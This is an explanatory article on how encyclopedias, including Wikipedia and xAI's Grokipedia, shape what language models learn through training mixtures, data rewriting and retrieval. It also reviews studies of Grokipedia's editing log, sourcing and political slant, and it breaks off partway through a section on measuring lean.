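# Encyclopedias written by AI developers and their effect on what language models believe

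## How reference works enter a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of what they state about the world from reference works, above all Wikipedia, which volunteers write and edit in public. A company that builds a language model can also produce its own encyclopedia and train the model on that instead. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took a step in this direction in 2025 when it launched Grokipedia, whose articles Grok writes. How much switching encyclopedias changes a model depends first on how the text enters the model and how much of it there is.

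A *reference corpus* is a body of text, such as an encyclopedia, that people and models treat as a source of settled fact. Wikipedia is a *community-edited corpus*, meaning that many independent people can change it under public rules and the site keeps a public record of the changes. In an *owner-curated corpus*, one company or state writes, selects or approves the content. Owner-curated works are much older than AI. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) traces them from the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, which began to appear in 1926, to Ruwiki, a present-day pro-Russian offshoot of Wikipedia. Grokipedia belongs to this tradition, but its owner also trains a language model.

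### Two routes to an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. It uses its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for every token that could come next in a text. During training, software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens. After training on many sentences that name Canberra as Australia's capital, the model gives "Canberra" a high probability in new sentences on the subject too. An encyclopedia in the training text affects the finished model only through the weights. The model has no copy to consult, though it may be able to recite passages that appeared often in training.

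After pretraining, a model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of text. *Post-training* covers the later stages that produce the assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers. The developer then scores the model's own answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on one of its open models, describes more than 18 million examples for the imitation step alone, with many of the answers written by other language models. A developer could have those models write answers from its own encyclopedia, so the encyclopedia's content could also enter a model during post-training.

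A model's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it, but it still receives text as input. The operator places a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. Many chatbots also use *retrieval*, in which software searches for pages and adds what it finds to the input before the model answers.

An encyclopedia can therefore shape an answer through the model's weights or through pages the model looks up when answering. Edits reach the weights slowly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its fully open model family, dates the Wikipedia copy used in training to March 2023. A correction that a volunteer made that summer could reach the weights only through other web pages, which the institute collected up to the end of 2024. When a model looks up pages, an edit can change its answer the same day.

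Retrieval is also easier to trace and undo than training. Chatbots usually link to the pages they look up, but claims drawn from the weights come without a source. An operator can quickly drop a website from the search results, whereas removing what the model learned from it in training requires training the model again. A system prompt that tells the model to prefer one encyclopedia acts mostly through retrieval.

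### Wikipedia's share of the training text

The *mixture weight* of a source is its share of all training tokens, counting repeats:

$$\text{mixture weight} = \frac{\text{tokens in the source} \times \text{times the model sees them}}{\text{total training tokens}}$$

An encyclopedia of 5 billion tokens, repeated four times in a training run of 15 trillion tokens, would contribute 20 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the total.

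Some developers publish enough detail for anyone to do this calculation. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list the tokens and the number of passes for every source behind their model, Soofi S, and give NVIDIA's shares alongside their own. *Apertus* (2025) gives token counts for a Swiss open model. The table compares these with three older corpora: the Pile, from the research group EleutherAI; RedPajama, a public reconstruction of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model; and the Allen Institute's Dolma.

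| Training mixture | Encyclopedia text | Mixture weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | English Wikipedia, three passes | about 1.5% |
| RedPajama (2023) | 24 billion tokens, 20 languages | 2% |
| Dolma (2024) | 3.7 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | about 0.12% |
| *Apertus*, last of five stages | 33 billion tokens | at most 2.2% |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, first 94% of training | Wikipedia | 0.6% |
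| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, last 6% | Wikipedia | 1.3% |
| *Olmo 3*, main stage | 2.5 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | 0.04% |
| Droste and colleagues, first phase | English, 10 billion tokens, five passes | 0.22% |
| Droste and colleagues, second phase | English, 10 billion tokens, two passes | 0.32% |

These figures are approximate. Teams start from copies made on different dates, clean them differently and count with different tokenizers, which is presumably why one team's English Wikipedia is more than twice the size of another's. The Swiss figure is an upper limit, because the team may not have used every token it had set aside for that stage. Soofi S was trained on about 20 trillion tokens of a 23-trillion-token pool in its first phase, so it made a little more than four passes over Wikipedia instead of the planned five.

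Some recent training mixtures give Wikipedia no extra weight, contrary to a common claim, based largely on older corpora, that every mixture does, typically at two to five times its natural share. In the Allen Institute's *Olmo 3*, Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of both the raw pool and the final mixture, and training makes less than one full pass over their text. The team trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to estimate which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks, allowing a source to repeat roughly four to seven times. The same procedure tripled the share of code from GitHub. The institute's previous generation, OLMo 2, took its Wikipedia text from Dolma, and according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026) its models made between 1 and 1.5 passes over the whole mixture, depending on their size. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mixture of about 450 billion tokens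 with no separate encyclopedia source, so any Wikipedia text in it came from the general web crawl.

Wikipedia counts for more than its size partly because some developers repeat it and partly because of when it appears in training. NVIDIA divides pretraining into a phase that favours variety and a shorter one that favours quality, and names Wikipedia as its example of a high-quality source. The second phase began 94% of the way through pretraining for the model in the table, at 80% in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and at about 75% in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Changes to the weights get smaller towards the end of a run, and Droste and colleagues argue that the best text belongs there because the model consolidates it most effectively.

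There is some evidence that emphasising sources late in training works. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that average scores on Arabic, English and mathematics rose by 5–9% when chosen sources were given extra weight in the last 10% of training, with the largest gains in the fields that were boosted. A model's slant on a disputed subject could respond differently from its test scores. Late emphasis is also a modest part of total exposure. By the shares in the table, NVIDIA's model was trained on roughly 140 billion tokens of Wikipedia in its long first phase and under 20 billion in the second.

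Wikipedia also influences which other text enters a training corpus. RedPajama's builders, for example, filtered web pages with a classifier that selected those resembling Wikipedia.

An encyclopedia can influence a model more than its share of all training tokens suggests, probably mainly because its share of the text varies so much by subject. An article on the boiling point of water is one page among a great many, but an article on a minor politician or a small town, together with the sites that copy it, may be most of the training text on that subject. An encyclopedia with a mixture weight of 0.1% could supply half the text on thousands of such subjects. A low mixture weight therefore does not by itself show that a curated corpus is harmless, particularly as experiments have found that small numbers of documents can change the claims a model outputs.

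Nobody outside the developers can do these calculations for the models that most people use. Droste and colleagues complain that most developers who release a model's weights disclose little more than a total token count, and the makers of the leading commercial chatbots do not publish tables of their training data by source. Even a published table may not list encyclopedias separately. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups them with news and articles in a row marked "Etc."

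A developer could give its own corpus a large share of the training data without doing anything unusual. In the first phase of Soofi S, a commercially licensed archive of German newspapers and trade journals makes up 1.3% of the data, six times the share of English Wikipedia. Shares can be even higher in academic experiments because they use less data in total. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Wikipedia is 6.0% of a mixture of about 60 billion tokens. An effect found at that share may not be as strong at 0.2%.

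### Rewriting text before training

A developer who has a model rewrite an encyclopedia before training on it is using a standard technique. Pratyush Maini and colleagues published a recipe for rephrasing web pages in 2024, and *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), by a later team, reports gains in those two fields. Developers usually rewrite text because good text is limited, and training on a new wording of a good page is more useful than training on the original again.

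Models now rewrite web text on a very large scale. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA applied five rewriting prompts to web pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also had models turn mathematical web pages into textbook sections and translate pages from nine languages into English. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, filtered and machine-written web text together make up about 49% of the data in the first phase of training.

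NVIDIA also rewrote Wikipedia. It ran the English articles through a Qwen model, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, and said the aim was to improve clarity and formatting. It dropped redirect and disambiguation pages and cut the References, See also, Notes and External Links sections, so the articles no longer list sources that a reader could check them against. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA wanted to change what the articles assert, but a model has reworded text that volunteers negotiated sentence by sentence.

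NVIDIA published its revised Wikipedia and other developers use it, so the revisions can end up in models that NVIDIA had no part in building. About 70% of the 12.5-trillion-token corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from NVIDIA's released collection, including the dataset that contains the revised Wikipedia. Droste and colleagues scheduled five passes over the same dataset.

Soofi S was also trained on SYNTH, a dataset of nearly 80 million machine-written samples generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, an average of more than 1,300 samples per article. With two passes, the English part of SYNTH contributes 120 billion tokens to the first phase, compared with 50 billion for all of English Wikipedia. Whoever picks the articles for such a dataset therefore has more influence, measured in tokens, than the mixture weight of "Wikipedia" would suggest.

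Developers take some precautions to keep the rewriting model from influencing the text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the work among many models so that no single model's quirks dominate. For machine translation into Indian languages, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines automatic checks with human review of a sample, so no person reads most of the documents. NVIDIA's audits found that some of the models writing its post-training examples promoted nationalistic narratives or sided with particular political entities, and the company deleted examples that matched phrases such as "our values". This kind of filter can catch slogans, but it can't detect when a model has left out a fact.

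The engineering is the same whether the aim is tidier formatting or a different account of history. An owner-curated encyclopedia differs from ordinary rewriting in who decides the content and whether anyone else can see the changes. On Wikipedia, editors argue on public talk pages and every article has a public history. NVIDIA made its choices alone, but it released the revised text, so critics can compare it with the original. Prospect's columnist found that Grokipedia's article about him gave the wrong subtitle for his first book. He could suggest a correction with a citation, but only Grok could check the suggestion and make the edit. A developer could also train a model on a version of its encyclopedia that it never publishes, leaving outsiders with only the model's answers to examine.

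### Belief, framing and three kinds of change

A *model belief* is a claim that a model asserts and acts on consistently across questions, wordings and tasks. The term implies nothing about inner experience. Testers check for a belief by asking about the claim in many forms, including a plain question, a multiple-choice item, a question in another language, and a challenge from a user who insists on the opposite. They also set tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. If training has taught the model that a certain bridge closed in 2019, its driving directions should avoid that bridge. A model that says the bridge is closed but still plans a route over it has learned to repeat the claim but does not believe it in this sense. Testers then measure the belief as the fraction of all these probes on which the output fits the claim.

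Some studies report perplexity, which is easier to compute and measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. Training on almost any text lowers the model's perplexity on similar text, including text it later contradicts. Lower perplexity shows that the model has become familiar with the material, but researchers need further tests to establish whether it believes what the material says.

*Framing* is the choice of emphasis, wording and sources that slants an account without stating anything false. Fact-checking will not reveal it, so researchers compare two accounts of the same subject. They can record which facts each one includes, which of two rival terms it uses and whom it cites, or ask raters to place each text on a scale without telling them where it came from. To find out whether a corpus caused the slant, they need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on that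 corpus. Even then, the comparison shows only how much the two accounts differ. Deciding which is closer to neutral takes a separate judgement, and raters, whether human or machine, have their own slant.

An owner can change a corpus by omitting material, rewording it or changing its sources. An owner might omit, for example, the passage that Prospect identifies as Musk's apparent breaking point with Wikipedia. It reported that he had twice made a gesture at the 2025 presidential inauguration that many people interpreted as a fascist salute, an interpretation he denies. Omitting the passage would add no falsehood to the encyclopedia, but a model trained on it would have to learn of the episode from other pages. It surely would for an event with this much news coverage, but it might not for an obscure one.

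Rewording can be as small as one word in a title. Wikipedia has an article on the "Great Replacement conspiracy theory", the idea that elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with immigrants. Grokipedia's title omits the word "conspiracy", and Prospect's columnist judged its text far more sympathetic to the idea.

In his own Grokipedia entry, 23 of the 98 citations lead to his personal website, compared with 3 of 29 on Wikipedia, which discourages people from serving as sources on themselves. The Grokipedia article is also nearly five times as long and very flattering.

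A change in an encyclopedia's sources probably affects a model differently through retrieval than through training. A retrieved page can include its citations, which the model may follow or pass on to the user. A training copy like NVIDIA's lacks the reference list, so new sources can affect the weights only through the text based on them.

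## Grokipedia and the record of who changes it

In June 2025, four months before Grokipedia opened, Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data take in far too much garbage.

Grokipedia grew out of a conversation at the All-In podcast's conference in September 2025, where Musk described how Grok used Wikipedia and other sources to build a fuller knowledge of the world. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, suggested publishing that knowledge base as "Grokipedia". Musk announced the project on 30 September, in a post that Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reproduces. He promised "a massive improvement over Wikipedia" and called the encyclopedia a necessary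 step towards xAI's goal of understanding the universe. He had accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias for years, and in October he delayed the launch to "purge out the propaganda".

Grokipedia opened on 27 October as version 0.1. Fortune (2025) reported 885,279 articles the next day, compared with more than seven million on the English Wikipedia. Grok had written some of them from scratch and copied others from Wikipedia almost word for word, with a licence notice at the end. Musk said a few days later that the copying was deliberate and that the team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content.

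Version 0.2 followed on 21 November, and the site grew to about 5.6 million articles by early 2026. By August its landing page put the number at more than six million, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Teslarati quotes Musk as saying that he will rename the site Encyclopedia Galactica once it is good enough ("long way to go") and send copies etched in stone to the Moon and Mars.

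The owner's name has changed too. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in 2026, and the AI business became SpaceXAI. In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift towards the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). He gave no timeline (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI*, 2026), and SpaceXAI was still the name in general use at the start of December.

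### Has Grok trained on it?

Outsiders do not know whether the company has trained any Grok model on Grokipedia. Musk's June 2025 post is good evidence that he intended to retrain on rewritten text of some kind, but much weaker evidence that the company did so or that the text it used was the public version of Grokipedia.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, more than three months before Grokipedia, so its original training cannot have included the published site, although it could have included earlier rewritten text that xAI had not released. The company's model card for Grok 4 lists "internally generated data" among its sources but does not describe it. Later versions could have learned from the site. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that release in August 2026, and Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon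 processing, safety upgrades* (2026) reported the next in September. By then Grokipedia had been online for most of a year.

Grokipedia's articles may have entered Grok's training data even if the company didn't choose them as a source. They are on the open web, so an ordinary crawl may have collected them for Grok and for other companies' models, unless a developer filtered them out. Accidental exposure of this kind would probably be small compared with deliberate repetition, and only the developer's own records would show which happened.

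### Who proposes the changes, and who approves them

The editing process is easier to study because Grokipedia published it for part of the site's life. A registered reader highlights a passage and fills in a form proposing a change. The suggestion stays "in review" until Grok approves or rejects it, and Grok makes the changes it approves. The journalist Charlie Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, describes one attempt to correct an article this way. An experienced Wikipedia editor with the pseudonym Belmont, who had submitted more than 100 suggestions, pointed Grok to his blog post listing the errors, asked it to confirm that the post was accurate, and told it to make any necessary corrections.

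In Grokipedia's first weeks, readers could not see which edits Grok had made (PolitiFact, 2025). The site later added a public log of suggestions and decisions to each article, and a sitewide page of live edits. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected the live edits from October 2025 to January 2026. Its analysis in CJR, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok's own suggestions spiked in December, overtook those from people and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total.

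Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so the figures show no sign that it favored its own. In one case it proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's page that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as a minor interpersonal conflict. But a model that checks its own proposals is a poor substitute for a second editor, because an error that led it to make a suggestion can also lead it to approve that suggestion. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before had mentioned him several times. CJR also observed that many of Grok's suggestions seemed to draw on trending topics or the day's news on X, which Musk owns.

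DiResta, of Georgetown University, and Robertson, of Stanford, used a different method to build a larger sample. Grokipedia doesn't publish a ranking of its pages, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles containing the word a user types. They entered the 10,000 most common words from Grokipedia's titles and obtained more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggested edits.

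Two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8% of the suggestions. This is lower than the Tow Center's figure but does not contradict it, because the later study covers the whole period from launch to summer, including the early weeks when people made most of the suggestions and the months after April when only people made any. The study also leans towards popular pages, though popularity is hard to judge from the site's own view counter. The counter shows over 83 million views for Barack Obama's page alone, while the analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the entire site in June 2026. The counter probably includes a great many automated requests.

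Thirteen contributors made 42.6% of all human suggestions, about 40,000 edits, and the busiest submitted more than 8,000 across 4,000 pages. More than half of contributors made only one suggestion.

### The rewrite in March and the halt in April

On 14 March 2026 somebody at the company, or some automated process, seems to have rewritten the encyclopedia wholesale. DiResta and Robertson inferred this from damage to the log. The site ties each suggestion to the exact passage the reader highlighted. When the rewrite changed those passages, the software could no longer find them, and it changed the status of suggestions Grok had accepted months earlier to rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found".

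The two researchers caught this only because the Tow Center had kept a copy. The archived copy lists as approved all 10 suggestions that readers made during launch week for the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. The live site now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to contain the suggested changes. This looks more like a software error than an attempt to hide anything, but anyone who calculated Grok's acceptance rate from the current log would get a wrong answer, probably one that is too low.

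Grok's decisions on suggested edits halted six weeks later, falling to essentially zero across the whole sample after 25 April. The automated accounts had already stopped submitting edits, in stages, between March and mid-April. On ChatGPT's entry, Grok approved 12 edits on 24 April, the day they were submitted, and every later suggestion stayed in review. The researchers first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a dull and thoroughly documented fact, that SpaceX had made its initial public offering on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested it. Weeks later, Grokipedia's article on SpaceX, its parent company, still didn't mention the offering.

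They also considered whether junk submissions had overwhelmed the queue, but rejected this because 97% of submissions were tagged "UPDATE_INFORMATION" and Grok had been accepting 76.5% of those. The tag is weak evidence because it describes the kind of change, so a false or partisan claim could have it too. The high acceptance rate and the sudden stop across unrelated subjects are better evidence that somebody switched the system off.

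The company could edit articles without using the queue, so a frozen queue would not prove that the articles had stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson therefore compared copies from before and after 24 April in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. None of the roughly 480 pages they compared showed any change in the body text. If 1% of pages like these had changed, a sample of that size would have included at least one changed page more than 99% of the time. People tend to archive well-known pages, so the result is weaker evidence about obscure ones, although an active editor would be unlikely to start with those.

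There were 13,002 suggestions waiting by August. Many had probably been waiting since before the halt, because people reportedly submitted an average of 216 a week after April, or only about 3,000 over the fourteen weeks. The Tow Center had found that the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, so most suggestions had apparently been decided very quickly while thousands of others were left undecided.

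The company gave no public explanation. Updates resumed in September 2026, when Grok began to process readers' suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* reported that the entries on Obama and Musk were among the first Grok rechecked. Sina's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) describes version 0.3, which arrived at the end of the month with a redesigned home page and live-edit page. The earlier live feed had stopped working sometime between 12 January and 5 March.

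What a model learns from Grokipedia therefore depends on when the site was copied. Copies from 13 and 15 March could differ throughout, while copies from May and August would be nearly identical and equally out of date. Other companies' chatbots also cite the site, and they were retrieving its April text all summer.

### Four ways to control an encyclopedia

Grokipedia's owner has the final say over its content, as do the owners of some other large encyclopedias. Users write Baidu Baike, but the Chinese search company Baidu runs it. Ruwiki, a pro-Russian offshoot of Wikipedia, began in 2023 under a former head of the Russian organisation that supports Wikipedia.

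| | Who may change an entry | Who reviews the change | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone, usually with immediate effect | Other volunteers, mostly after publication | Past versions, reversals and talk-page arguments |
| Grokipedia | Grok; registered readers may suggest changes | Grok | A log of suggestions and decisions, which has proved unstable |
| Baidu Baike | Users who register with their real names | Baidu's reviewers, before publication | Past published versions |
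| Ruwiki | Registered users and the site's own editors | Editors and experts whom the operator chooses | Page histories, as on Wikipedia |

Volunteers write Baidu Baike, as they do other community-edited corpora, but Baidu checks every change before readers see it and requires state media as sources on sensitive topics. Even a volunteer who writes an entire article on one of those topics can't contradict the official account, and the real-name rule puts anyone who tries at personal risk. Ruwiki kept many of Wikipedia's features, including page histories, but its operator keeps articles within Russian law. The page histories are useful to researchers, though they don't give dissenting editors any power.

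Wikipedia differs mainly in keeping a record of disagreements, which lets editors reopen a question years later. When an editor loses an argument, the site keeps the deleted wording, the reason for deleting it, and the account names or IP addresses of those involved. This openness has limits. Some volunteers have extra powers, such as locking pages and hiding particular versions, and the site blocks AI-written submissions. Open editing also does not guarantee neutrality, since the people who edit may share a slant.

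Grokipedia's log improves on private review by showing readers rejected suggestions and sometimes Grok's reasons, but readers can appeal only to Grok. Review is also fast when the system is running, and a person with a false statement in their biography might prefer a three-minute decision from a machine to a long argument with volunteers.

### What the logs leave out

The edit logs show fairly clearly who controls Grokipedia. Grok proposes most of the changes and decides on all of them, and the company can stop the process for five months without telling anyone. The logs are much less informative about what the articles contain. Several hundred thousand articles existed before anyone suggested an edit, and roughly nine in ten of the popular pages that DiResta and Robertson found had no suggestions. Most of the text therefore comes from Grok's first draft or from later rewriting, and the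 log records neither as a series of edits. It also counts a corrected date of birth the same as a new account of a war.

The instructions that Grok follows are another gap in the record, though some are visible. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* describes criteria for low-priority sources, which include "emotional bias", labels such as "pseudoscience" and a failure to present alternative perspectives. A medical body that calls a treatment pseudoscience could rank below a website that treats the matter as open. A rule like this can affect thousands of articles, but the log would show each resulting change as an ordinary decision by Grok.

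Nobody outside the company can tell how far Musk or his staff adjust such rules. CJR quotes Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, calling Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". That fairly describes who owns it and who could change it, but does not establish that Musk has directed any particular article. Central control is also compatible with good articles. DiResta and Robertson describe many Grokipedia articles as well structured and thorough, although DiResta has publicly objected to false claims in her own entry. A log with no suspicious edits would not rule out interference, because the company could give Grok new instructions and have it rewrite every article without any suggested edits.

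## Comparisons of the texts with Wikipedia

Researchers can get around the gaps in the edit logs by comparing Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's on the same subjects. At least eight teams have done this since the launch. They broadly agree that Grokipedia took much of its initial text from Wikipedia, that it uses different and often weaker sources, and that it is somewhat to the right of Wikipedia politically. They agree less on the size and cause of the political difference.

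### How much Grok copied

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, made the largest comparison. In the days after the launch they downloaded 883,858 articles, 99.8% of the site, and matched them by title with a copy of Wikipedia from the same week. They cut every article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens and used an embedding model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings got similar lists. They measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match.

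About 56% of the entries carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77. These scores are not percentages of copied words, and two articles written independently about the same town would still score well above zero.

The notice doesn't reliably show what Grok copied. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) treated every entry with a notice as an unchanged copy, but *To wiki, perchance to groki* (Bayer and Mitchsavl, 2026) points out that exact copies would have scored 1. Some entries without a notice contain Wikipedia's text word for word. Triedman and Mantzarlis found an entry on an Indian power station that reproduces Wikipedia's typing error, "Commissioned on 1996".

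Hadad and colleagues used each Wikipedia page's views, references, recent edits and recent reversals of edits to model which pages Grok rewrote. Whether Grokipedia had an entry depended mostly on the page's popularity. The estimated probability was 0.005 for a page with few views and 0.83 for one with very many, other things equal. Among the included pages, Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references and those that Wikipedia's editors were disputing. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that entries on subjects Wikipedia lists as controversial had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other entries, and 93% of them had no notice. Somebody may have told Grok to concentrate on disputed subjects, or Grok may have rewritten pages wherever it had plenty of sources, since the number of references was the strongest predictor.

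Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, combining eight measures of similarity into one score. The pairs fell into two groups. In 34% of them, the Grokipedia article was close to Wikipedia's, and in the other 66% it was clearly different. In the second group, Grokipedia's articles averaged about 9,000 words and Wikipedia's 6,900. By a standard readability formula, Grokipedia's articles in this group required almost 17 years of schooling, compared with 11 for Wikipedia's.

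These figures all describe the launch version, and the site has changed a lot since. Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026), in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, followed articles on 1,387 American and German cities from October to December 2025, across the update to version 0.2. The Wikipedia notice appeared on 174 of them in October and on none in December. Articles that lost the notice ended up further from Wikipedia than articles that had never had one, so Grok had probably rewritten them rather than just deleting the notice. Training a model on a recent copy of Grokipedia would therefore probably expose it to less of Wikipedia's wording than the launch figures suggest.

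### Which sources the articles cite

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of about 880 frequently disputed sources, rated from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both encyclopedias' citations against it. They found that 11.7% of the Grokipedia entries without a Wikipedia notice cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects.

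That ratio overstates the difference, because Grokipedia's articles have about twice as many citations as Wikipedia's and so more chances to include a bad one. Across the whole site, blacklisted sources made up only about 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations, though this was nearly four times their share on Wikipedia. "Generally unreliable" sources made up 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.9% on Wikipedia, and "generally reliable" ones made up 7.7%, compared with 12.7%. In a preview for Indicator, Mantzarlis counted 2.6 million Grokipedia citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors discourage, 6.0% of the total. They include 42 to the neo-Nazi website Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars, neither of which Wikipedia cites.

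Grokipedia also cited Grok itself. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to Grok conversations that X users had shared. One is cited for a sentence near the start of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, and that conversation begins with a user asking Grok to dig up some dirt on him. If xAI trained a later Grok on that article, the new model would learn from an older model's answer to a loaded question.

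In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) classify each citation by the kind of institution behind it. They first released the study in December 2025 and have since redone it with 1,000 article pairs collected in September 2026, containing nearly 600,000 citations. Academic work makes up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's, and journalism makes up 43.5% and 30.9% respectively. The share of user-generated material, such as tweets and personal blogs, is 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia, and the share from think tanks and campaigning organisations is 2.7 times as high.

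A language model sorted these citations into categories, and a second model gave the same category for 82% of a test sample. Where the models differed, human coders mostly disagreed with each other too, so the boundaries between categories such as news and opinion are unclear. The gap in academic citations is probably too wide for such errors to explain. It seems to conflict with Triedman and Mantzarlis's count of 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and two among Wikipedia's. But counting websites misses books. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified those by the book itself, most often as academic.

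Mohammadi and Yasseri scored the cited news outlets for political leaning. In the articles that differed most from Wikipedia, Grokipedia's sources were further right on average, especially on religion, history, and literature and art. But many individual articles had sources further left than Wikipedia's, and the outlets Grokipedia cited most often were still mainly left-leaning. The scores reflect which social media users share an outlet, so they are weak evidence of the leaning of the particular report an article cites.

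### Slant in the wording

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) scored the text of Grokipedia and Wikipedia on six subjects that divide Americans: abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles in both encyclopedias had average scores on the left. Grokipedia's articles scored further right than Wikipedia's on all six subjects, with a statistically significant difference on four, and reached about 0.6 on cannabis and gun control. Grokipedia's sentence scores were also more polarized, with a larger cluster at the right end of the scale.

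The study covers only six pairs of articles, and the classifier seems to respond to subject matter as well as slant. It labelled a sentence giving the death toll of the Sandy Hook school shooting as left-leaning and one about a Czech constitutional amendment on armed self-defence as right-leaning, though both could appear in a neutral article. A classifier built on newspapers may also put the centre in the wrong place for encyclopedias, so the finding that Grokipedia is to the right of Wikipedia is more reliable than the finding that both are on the left.

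Hadad and colleagues found more similarities than differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia in 395 popular articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They extracted who does what to whom in each article, and whether the act is friendly or hostile. For more than three-quarters of the people and organisations, the balance of friendly and hostile acts was nearly the same in both encyclopedias. The exceptions were clearest in the introductions. Grokipedia's introductions to Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth had a larger share of admiring sentences than Wikipedia's and gave less space to controversy.

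Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used a larger and more international sample of 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world, with articles downloaded in March 2026. They had four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) rate every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased for or against their subjects, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four models' ratings showed more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was small in Grok's.

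The study used political scientists' scores for each politician's party to find out whom the bias favoured. Grokipedia's articles were most favourable to politicians from parties on the economic right and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. They also favoured politicians from parties committed to democratic norms, so describing Grokipedia as far-right would be too simple. Wikipedia's articles were somewhat more favourable to socially liberal politicians. Party ideology and the choice of judge together accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings but only 6% in Wikipedia's.

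The judges differed in strictness. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral, and the team did not check any of the ratings against human readers. The direction of the result is therefore much more reliable than the percentages.

### A stretched spectrum

Grokipedia might be kinder to the right because it favours Republicans, because it favours Musk's allies, or because it exaggerates whatever politics a person already has. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing biographies of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026, and of 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections.

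Their classifier takes one sentence at a time and estimates the probability that its author supports conservatives and, separately, that its author supports liberals. The *lean* of a biography with $n$ sentences is the average difference between the two:

$$\text{lean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{\text{conservative}} - p_i^{\text{liberal}}\right)$$

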